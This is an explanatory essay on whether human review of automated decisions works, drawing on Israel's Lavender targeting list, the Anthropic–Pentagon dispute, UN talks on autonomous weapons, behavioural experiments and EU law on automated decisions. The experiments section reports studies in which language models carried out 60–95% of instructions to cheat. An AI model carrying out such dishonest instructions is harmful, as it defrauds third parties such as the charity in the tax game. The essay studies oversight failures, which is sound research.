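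The two accounts contradict each other on that last point, but they could both be right about the checks, because officers in a hurry may ignore a rule that requires independent examination. The military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a report held by the AI Incident Database. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the military opens its systems to them.

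### What 20 seconds can catch

If the officers' figures are right, the arithmetic for the whole list is short:

- People wrongly flagged: 10% × 37,000 = 3,700
- Time to review everyone: 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One officer working 40 hours a week could have approved the entire list in just over five weeks.

Both results are rough, because the 20 seconds is one person's habit and the 10% comes from a sample. If the sample was 300 names, ordinary sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so the 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The error rate also measures only whether someone had a link to Hamas or a smaller armed group. A person can have such a link without being a fighter whom the law allows an army to kill, so the share of unlawful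 targets could be higher.

Checking that the target is male can reveal that the program flagged a woman by mistake, but not that it flagged a man who merely has the same name as a militant or bought a militant's old phone. According to +972's sources, Lavender made both of these errors with men.

The officers' approval was a nominal review, because they had neither the time nor the information to notice that they had the wrong man. There is still some case for calling it a decision. The officers had more authority than Australia's aged-care delegates and could refuse a name, and their commanders had tested the list before relying on it. Doctors also act on blood tests with known error rates without repeating each test, but a doctor who gets a surprising result can look at the patient. The commanders who saw the sample and accepted an error rate of one in ten made the real decision.

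### The limit on civilian deaths

Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the officers' claim that the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a low-level militant and higher for a leader. The military replied in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

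If the officers are right, this limit mattered far more than Lavender's accuracy. In 1,000 strikes on low-level targets with a limit of 15 bystander deaths per strike, about 100 would be aimed at the wrong person. A perfect program would prevent those 100 strikes, but the limit would still permit up to 13,500 bystander deaths in the other 900. That is a maximum, since many strikes would kill fewer than 15. People could set this limit without software, as they did the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit.

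### Who answers under the law of armed conflict

Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel and the United States never joined it, but most governments and lawyers regard the duty to verify as binding on every state.

A soldier under fire may have only two seconds to decide, but an officer waiting for a man to go home to bed has hours, so a 20-second approval is very hard to defend as doing everything feasible. Israel could reply that the intelligence work behind the database was itself verification. That would be a good answer if analysts did examine each person independently, as the military maintains.

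A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it answers for a breach of this duty without proof of what any individual intended. It owes reparation for unlawful attacks, much as Michigan had to pay for what its agency did. Michigan's claimants could sue in Michigan, but a family in Gaza has almost nowhere to bring a claim, because foreign courts generally grant states immunity and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states.

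Punishing a person is harder still. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who trusted Lavender and mistook a baker for a militant did not intend to attack a civilian, and carelessness isn't enough for this crime.

The commander who approved the list knew more. If one target in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 strikes are all aimed at the right person is

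0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027, or about 1 in 38,000.

He can be practically certain that some of the 100 are civilians, even though he thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that any one of them is. Whether this amounts to intent is unsettled. Prosecutors have to prove a crime in a particular attack, and a defence lawyer would argue that accepting mistakes is different from aiming at civilians. In a 2003 case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough, but many lawyers read the Rome Statute more strictly.

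Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it works badly against a commander whose soldiers trusted a poor list. If every officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, and a program can't commit one. This leaves something close to a responsibility gap in criminal law, but hardly a moral one, since the people in charge knew the error rate.

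The limits on civilian deaths may be more useful to prosecutors. Launching an attack is also a war crime if the attacker knows it will cause civilian deaths clearly excessive for the military advantage expected. An order that allows 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant is good evidence of what its author knew, but it doesn't settle what "clearly excessive" means, and no treaty gives a number.

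These cases are difficult even when no software is involved. In November 2024, judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The warrants included their alleged responsibility as superiors for attacks on civilians, but the judges found enough evidence for only two incidents.

### Fewer deaths per strike, or more strikes

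Supporters of such systems have a reasonable case. Human analysts also confuse people with the same name, and nobody has published an error rate for lists that the Israeli military made without Lavender. Software could check a target against more sources than an analyst can read, or warn that a second family has moved into the building. RUSI accepts that artificial intelligence could make targeting more precise but judges that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

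Speed was part of the attraction from the start. The copy of Abraham's article on Progressive Hub quotes a book by the officer who then led Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, who complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An army that removes the bottleneck can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. If a new system halves the civilian deaths per strike and the army triples its strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half, so supporters could correctly cite the lower rate and critics the higher total.

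Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that these systems mainly serve to excuse harm. He says responsibility is split among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians, and a government can present dead civilians as a computational error. His essay treats genocide as established and is not a neutral account of the war. His warning about excuses is sound, but it doesn't describe Israel's defence very well. The military insisted that human analysts make the decisions, and it never blamed Lavender. If analysts do make the decisions in the way the military means, particular people would have to answer for each strike.

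### A supplier that refused: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American rule on human involvement is a Pentagon directive whose last known revision was in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every target. Because it covers weapons, it may not apply to a program that only recommends names.

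Such programs are now in regular use. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, which American forces also use to find targets. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates Claude's first use in military operations to 2024. None of this shows that Claude has ever chosen a person to attack.

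Anthropic's contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, describes the dispute that followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. One stated reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Officials feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote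 off-switch.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who gets to decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an army cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But "lawful" is a weak limit while governments still disagree about what the law on autonomous weapons requires. The Pentagon also could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk.

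The courts have split, partly because two different laws are involved. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that a supplier can be a risk whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress was concerned with sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

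In Michigan, the software companies argued that they had only built what the agency ordered. Anthropic instead set a limit on the use of its models in autonomous warfare, but the practical effect so far has been modest. The Pentagon moved Maven to other models, and the limit might not have stopped a system like Lavender, since a human approved each name and the warfare was arguably not autonomous.

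### "Meaningful human control" at the United Nations

Since 2013, campaigners have asked for a treaty guaranteeing "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that a person understands the target and its surroundings, has time to think, and can stop the attack. The officer with 20 seconds could stop the attack but could not meet the other two conditions.

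The word "meaningful" matters because UN guidance, cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An officer who glances at a name has intervened, so a treaty that banned only weapons that fit this description would not cover Lavender.

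In November 2026, the 128 members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. That week the Red Cross urged governments to act at once (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

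*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft through the last night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and on 21 November the members agreed only that experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it is binding.

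The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. It gives the experts a text to write, but Russia and the United States can block that text as easily as they blocked this one. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now seek them elsewhere. States did that for landmines in 1997, with a treaty that neither Russia nor the United States has joined.

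## Experiments on whether machines make people feel, or seem, less responsible

Campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" over weapons, and several American states require insurers to have a clinician make any decision to refuse care. Both approaches are based on the assumption that the person overseeing the machine will feel responsible for the result and therefore check it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, at first with games played for small sums of money and more recently with caseworkers.

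The experiments measure different things. Felt responsibility is how responsible people say they feel. Attributed blame is how harshly others judge or punish them. Accuracy is how often they get the answer right. One can rise while another falls, so an agency can't learn from an experiment on guilt whether its staff catch errors.

### Cheating through a machine

The best-known experiments on bad behaviour use a die. A participant sees a roll in private, reports a number and earns that many US cents. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran this task with 597 people, for ten rolls each. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the rest told a program how to report for them.

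| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each of the six numbers | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, everyone outside the control group could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

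Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the dishonest part. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a 6 after a roll of 1, but someone who uses a dial can turn it towards profit and leave the program to misreport the rolls.

The figure of 15% may exaggerate this. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end meant completely honest reports, so people choosing at random would pick it about 14% of the time. Participants probably weren't choosing at random, but some may have taken the dial as an invitation to balance two respectable goals. The researchers got similar results after relabelling the ends so that both referred only to profit, which partly answers this objection.

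It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the machine itself. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a program. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not request significantly more cheating from the program than from the human. A tax game did show a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a program to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%.

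The human and machine agents differed far more than the people instructing them. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of them in the tax game and 95% in the die game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. A rules-based program like Michigan's MiDAS, however, carries out every instruction, whereas a clerk told to treat an unanswered letter as fraud might object.

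The reported target at naviHealth roughly resembles the dial. A manager who tells staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of a forecast never has to tell anyone to send a particular patient home early. Robodebt and MiDAS resemble the dial less, because officials wrote out the harsh rules in full.

People seem less tempted to act badly when they share a decision with a computer than when they give it a vague goal and let it decide. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) used a dictator game, in which one side divides money and the recipient has no say. The decider could give everyone €10, or take €12 and leave the recipient €2. Some people decided alone, while others shared the decision with a second person or a computer. When the decision was shared, the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose selfishly as often as human players had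 in earlier rounds.

Kirchkamp and Strobel predicted that people would choose most selfishly when paired with another human. Selfish choices were most common in those pairs, less common among people paired with a computer, and least common among people deciding alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment had 399 participants, but only about 61 active deciders in each version. With groups that small, it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, so a moderate effect may exist.

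Unlike the people with the dial, these deciders had to choose the selfish option openly. Both results therefore fit the idea that vagueness encourages cheating, but neither shows that people behave worse merely because a computer is involved.

### Feeling less responsible

The dictator games also measured how responsible and how guilty people felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another human felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. The averages imply a drop of about 16 points for those who shared it with a computer, which was not significantly different from the drop with a human partner. Having any partner seems to make people feel less responsible, but those who shared the decision did not feel significantly less guilty.

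In a 2017 conference paper with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the later versions report none. The choice of measure may explain the difference, since people paired with a computer did feel more responsible for the payment of the other player on their side, who had no say in the computer version of the game.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when a system restricts a person's choices. They had 274 people watch videos from a self-flying delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, six actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine situations, it always left the correct action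 available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. They had also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the only action they could choose was the right one.

Australia's aged-care delegates are in much the same position as these participants, except that they have no assurance that the one available result is correct. On this evidence, many of them probably don't feel very responsible for the funding levels they sign.

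People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six. An agency could therefore remove clearly bad options without making its staff feel much less responsible. But it could also misuse this finding by adding a second option that looks real but changes nothing, to make staff feel responsible for results they don't control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their own button for rejecting every action was nearly one, since it couldn't save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

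The participants were online volunteers, no real drone was at risk, and they reported their feelings only once, at the end. Feelings of responsibility may also have little effect on behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

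### What other people blame them for

How guilty an official feels may not match how much others blame them. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used money to measure blame. At a German university, 149 people each solved ten picture puzzles, then decided whether a stranger's bonus should depend on their own answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm designed to be as accurate as the participants for the other 73. The stranger could then raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4.

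After good outcomes, it made no significant difference whether someone had delegated. After bad ones, strangers gave these average amounts, in units worth 10 cents each:

| Substitute on offer | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

All the averages are positive, so punishment typically meant a smaller reward. On average, people who failed through the algorithm received 44 cents more than people who failed by themselves, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The 10-cent difference for people who failed through a human substitute was not statistically significant.

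Feier and colleagues conclude that machines help people avoid punishment better than other humans do. To show that, they would need to compare the 44 cents with the 10 cents directly. A rough calculation from their published p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The experiment gives some evidence that delegating to a machine reduces punishment, but only weak evidence that it does so more than delegating to a person.

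Participants delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a human 46% of the time. The difference is not significant, so they did not seem to exploit the leniency. Participants who doubted their own answers were the most likely to delegate.

An MIT summary, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), describes experiments on racial bias in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held a person whose decision appeared biased less responsible if an AI system had contributed to it, but a human adviser's contribution had about the same effect. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much blame an official could avoid this way.

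Another experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), points partly the other way. Participants thought selfish people were more responsible when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice, yet punished both groups equally. Punishment depended instead on what the adviser had recommended. Compared with selfish people who received no advice, those advised to be selfish were punished less and those advised to be generous were punished more.

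Together, these studies suggest that acting on advice protects people somewhat from blame, and that advice from a machine protects them little more than advice from a person. Officials could already get that protection by hiring a consultant, but a consultant's report covers one policy, while a program can supply a recommendation for every case.

People may also put some of the blame on the program itself. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people see even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user, although they also regard it strongly as a tool. Blaming the program does little for someone whose benefits have stopped, because a program can't owe her an apology or the missing money.

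### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to see whether people accept an algorithm's advice too readily. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

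In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. In the second, they also showed selective acceptance of advice that matched a stereotype. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

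The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have been more careful about how their answers looked.

These experiments tested whether people prefer an algorithm's advice to an expert's. An agency mostly needs to know whether its staff do better or worse with the program than without it. Skitka and colleagues came closer to testing that in their flight simulator.

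Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, made that comparison with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, the American benefit for buying food. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers decided in advance how many would be wrong.

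Even a poor chatbot, right 53% to 73% of the time, raised average accuracy by 8 percentage points. One that was right at least 96% of the time raised it by 27 points. But the averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the results were:

| Suggestion | Caseworkers who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Correct | 73% |
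| Wrong | 20% |

Suppose an office handles 1,000 questions like these, and its chatbot is right about 900 of them. The correct suggestions would produce about 315 additional right answers, and the wrong ones would cause about 18 additional mistakes. The office would be much better off using the chatbot, but about 18 people would get bad advice that they would not have received otherwise, and the caseworkers couldn't easily tell which people they were. The caseworkers' beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

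Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on the easy questions, by about two-thirds. The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was right every time still got only 65% correct. Caseworkers overall said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They couldn't tell which suggestions to trust, though they were not too trusting or too sceptical in general.

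Participants don't seem to have spent extra time checking the suggestions. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. More than a third of participants failed a test of whether they were reading instructions carefully, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

Studies of real decisions have found different results on how well people override a program. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When the judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance.

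Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a more encouraging result at a hotline for reports of child abuse, where a software fault caused a program to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, and they were particularly good at not dismissing cases whose scores were too low.

These findings are compatible because the hotline staff had to notice that a score was badly out of line with what they knew about a family, while the judges were trying to improve on a program that was working as designed. Reviewers may help catch gross errors and still make decisions worse when they overrule a good program in ordinary cases. Critics of human-oversight rules, such as Ben Green, can cite the findings on judges, but the hotline findings are harder to reconcile with their argument.

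In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores but took notice of very high or very low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they explained this by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past. The transcripts alone can't show whether this was a shrewd criticism or a convenient excuse.

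In a field experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that human oversight of an algorithm can improve both efficiency and equity. They point out that people may have information the algorithm lacks, and may care about more than accuracy.

### From a six-cent die to a benefits office

Köbis and colleagues note that people who cheat in the die game are also more likely to dodge fares and mislead customers, so the game has some relevance outside the laboratory. But these are all small acts of dishonesty for personal gain. An honest participant earns 35 cents on average from ten rolls and a complete liar earns 60, so lying is worth about 25 cents. A caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit doesn't keep the money, and is more likely to be worried about a target, a backlog or a manager's opinion of her.

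Higher stakes could make people check cases more carefully or less. A doctor who might lose her licence has a strong reason to read the file, but a coordinator whose pay depends on matching a forecast has a strong incentive to avoid looking for exceptions. Raising the payments in a laboratory game would not reproduce either situation, because in these jobs the pressure comes from an employer who can reward one kind of mistake and punish the other.

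The games used to study blame leave out most of what happens after a public failure. The strangers in Feier's experiment had a few facts and one chance to adjust a payment, without help from journalists, lawyers or an inquiry. In real scandals, investigators can find out who chose the rule and what they knew. Automating Robodebt did not protect Withnell or Wilson from blame once Kilgour had read their emails, but nearly all the recipients had received their debts years earlier.

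The experiments with caseworkers are more relevant to public agencies, but they mainly measure accuracy or results. The best-controlled findings about felt responsibility come from students and online volunteers. No field trial has yet shown that making caseworkers feel more responsible leads them to catch more of a program's errors. The food-stamp results suggest one reason it might not, since caring more won't necessarily help a caseworker who can't recognise a wrong answer. She may need more time than 37 seconds, or the text of the rule beside the suggestion.

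An agency could test how well its own reviewers catch mistakes without a laboratory. Airports already test X-ray operators by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of bags. A benefits office could similarly add invented files with known mistakes to its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. It would then know whether its human check worked before real claimants had to depend on it.

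## European rights to a human decision

In 1978 France banned public bodies and companies from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone, and the European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. In 2024 the EU added the AI Act, which also covers decisions that people make with a program's help. Neither law expressly requires an office to measure how many of a program's mistakes human reviewers catch.

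### What "solely" lets through

Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly counts. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
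- The person has explicitly consented.

Someone whose case falls under the GDPR's contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits office will usually rely on a national law instead, and the GDPR then leaves the safeguards to that law. The GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention as a safeguard, but a preamble isn't binding by itself. Someone claiming unemployment benefit may therefore have a weaker claim to speak to a human than someone applying for a credit card. For decisions that use health data, such as those on sickness benefit, the office needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

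An office could also try to avoid Article 22 altogether by having a person approve each decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", and on a literal reading a single click is an intervention. If an office issues 10,000 automated refusals a year and hires a clerk to approve each one in 20 seconds, the work takes about 56 hours. The office could then argue that Article 22 no longer applied to it, at a cost of about a week and a half's wages.

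European data protection regulators warned in guidelines they revised in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Australia's aged-care delegates would probably fail that test. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a claimant seldom knows what the reviewer did, because only the office has the records.

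### SCHUFA and the score that decides

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this loophole harder to use. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

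The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender that made the formal decision couldn't explain the score to the applicant, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to.

The court also treated Article 22 as a ban, with exceptions, that applies even if nobody complains. This settled an older argument, examined by Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, about whether the article bans such decisions or only gives people a right that they must invoke. The ban matters for benefits because most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it.

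"Draws strongly" remains vague. In SCHUFA's case the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but many programs have less influence. The Dutch childcare model only selected which applications staff would check, and the checkers never saw the score. A court might still say that the selection was itself a decision, since it could delay a family's money for months.

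SCHUFA also involved two organisations. When one office both runs the program and employs the caseworker, the gap in legal protection that worried the court does not arise. A judge could still apply the same test, but would have to find out whether the caseworker had really considered the claim.

### An explanation the person can use

In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested the customer might not pay. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer spent years trying to get it.

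The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, nor is a description of every step in the calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For a refused benefit, the explanation could be, "If your record had shown redundancy instead of resignation, the program would have recommended payment."

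This standard is sensible because a claimant can check such a sentence against her own papers. It would also make it hard to accept the Dutch ministry's answer that it couldn't isolate the effect of any one indicator, since an office can rerun a single file with one fact changed.

A company that claims a trade secret must now show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't make trade secrets always exempt from disclosure. But the right to know covers only the automated decisions that Article 22 describes, so it doesn't apply if a human genuinely made the decision, however much the program influenced it.

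### The AI Act's rules for benefits and health care

The AI Act fills part of that gap. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk systems, including a program that only recommends a decision on unemployment benefit to a caseworker, one that flags claims for a fraud check, and one that allocates scarce hours of home care.

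Software that a private health insurer uses to decide whether a claim is valid falls outside the insurance category, so a European insurer with a program like nH Predict might be exempt from these duties. A program that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on health benefits is also exempt, on the grounds that the caseworker must read the relevant parts of the reports, though a caseworker with a long queue may read only the summary.

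The act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software. The Dutch model learned from past cases and would have counted as high-risk under the act.

For systems that qualify, the duties begin with the supplier. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The act requires all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate". A program whose results nobody may change, like Australia's aged-care tool, would be hard to reconcile with the override requirement.

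Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to staff with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend the system if it appears dangerous, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law puts too much of the burden of automation bias on suppliers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause it. A supplier can add an on-screen warning but can't cut a caseworker's load from 200 claims a day to 40. Article 26 doesn't mention time, and although a court could read "necessary support" to include it, the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

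Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to set out how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to a supervisory authority, but they don't need its approval, and they don't have to show that the system will do better than the staff it assists or replaces.

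The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of the program's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right, so a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the GDPR will limit its effect. It is probably most useful where the GDPR right doesn't apply because a caseworker really made the decision but relied on the program. BEUC, the European consumer federation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision, though the article's wording doesn't require this.

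### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed them by 16 months. The law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only five countries had by then given the Commission a final contact point for their supervisors, a step due a year earlier.

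| Duty | Who must act | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation that decides | Since May 2018 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Suppliers and deployers | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Deployers | August 2026 on paper |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27, for new benefits and health systems | Suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
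| The same articles, for public authorities' older systems | Suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The training duty originally required organisations to ensure a "sufficient" level of knowledge. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The omnibus did not change the substance of Articles 14 and 26. It lets a public body complete parts of its rights assessment by referring to the data protection assessment it has already done.

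The omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, which Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), in a manual for consumers, had said would start in August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who invokes the right today therefore has a good argument that it has started, but will find it harder to argue that any system yet qualifies as high-risk.

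The later deadline for older systems also covers copies installed later. If a supplier puts a program on the market in November 2027, an office can install another copy of the same design in 2029 and wait until August 2030 to comply. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and make few changes afterwards.

### Britain allows more and promises a human afterwards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in the British version. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Articles 22A to 22D have taken its place.

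The EU forbids solely automated decisions, with exceptions. Britain now allows most of them, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and makes a human available on request. Britain's old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they still matter for disability benefits.

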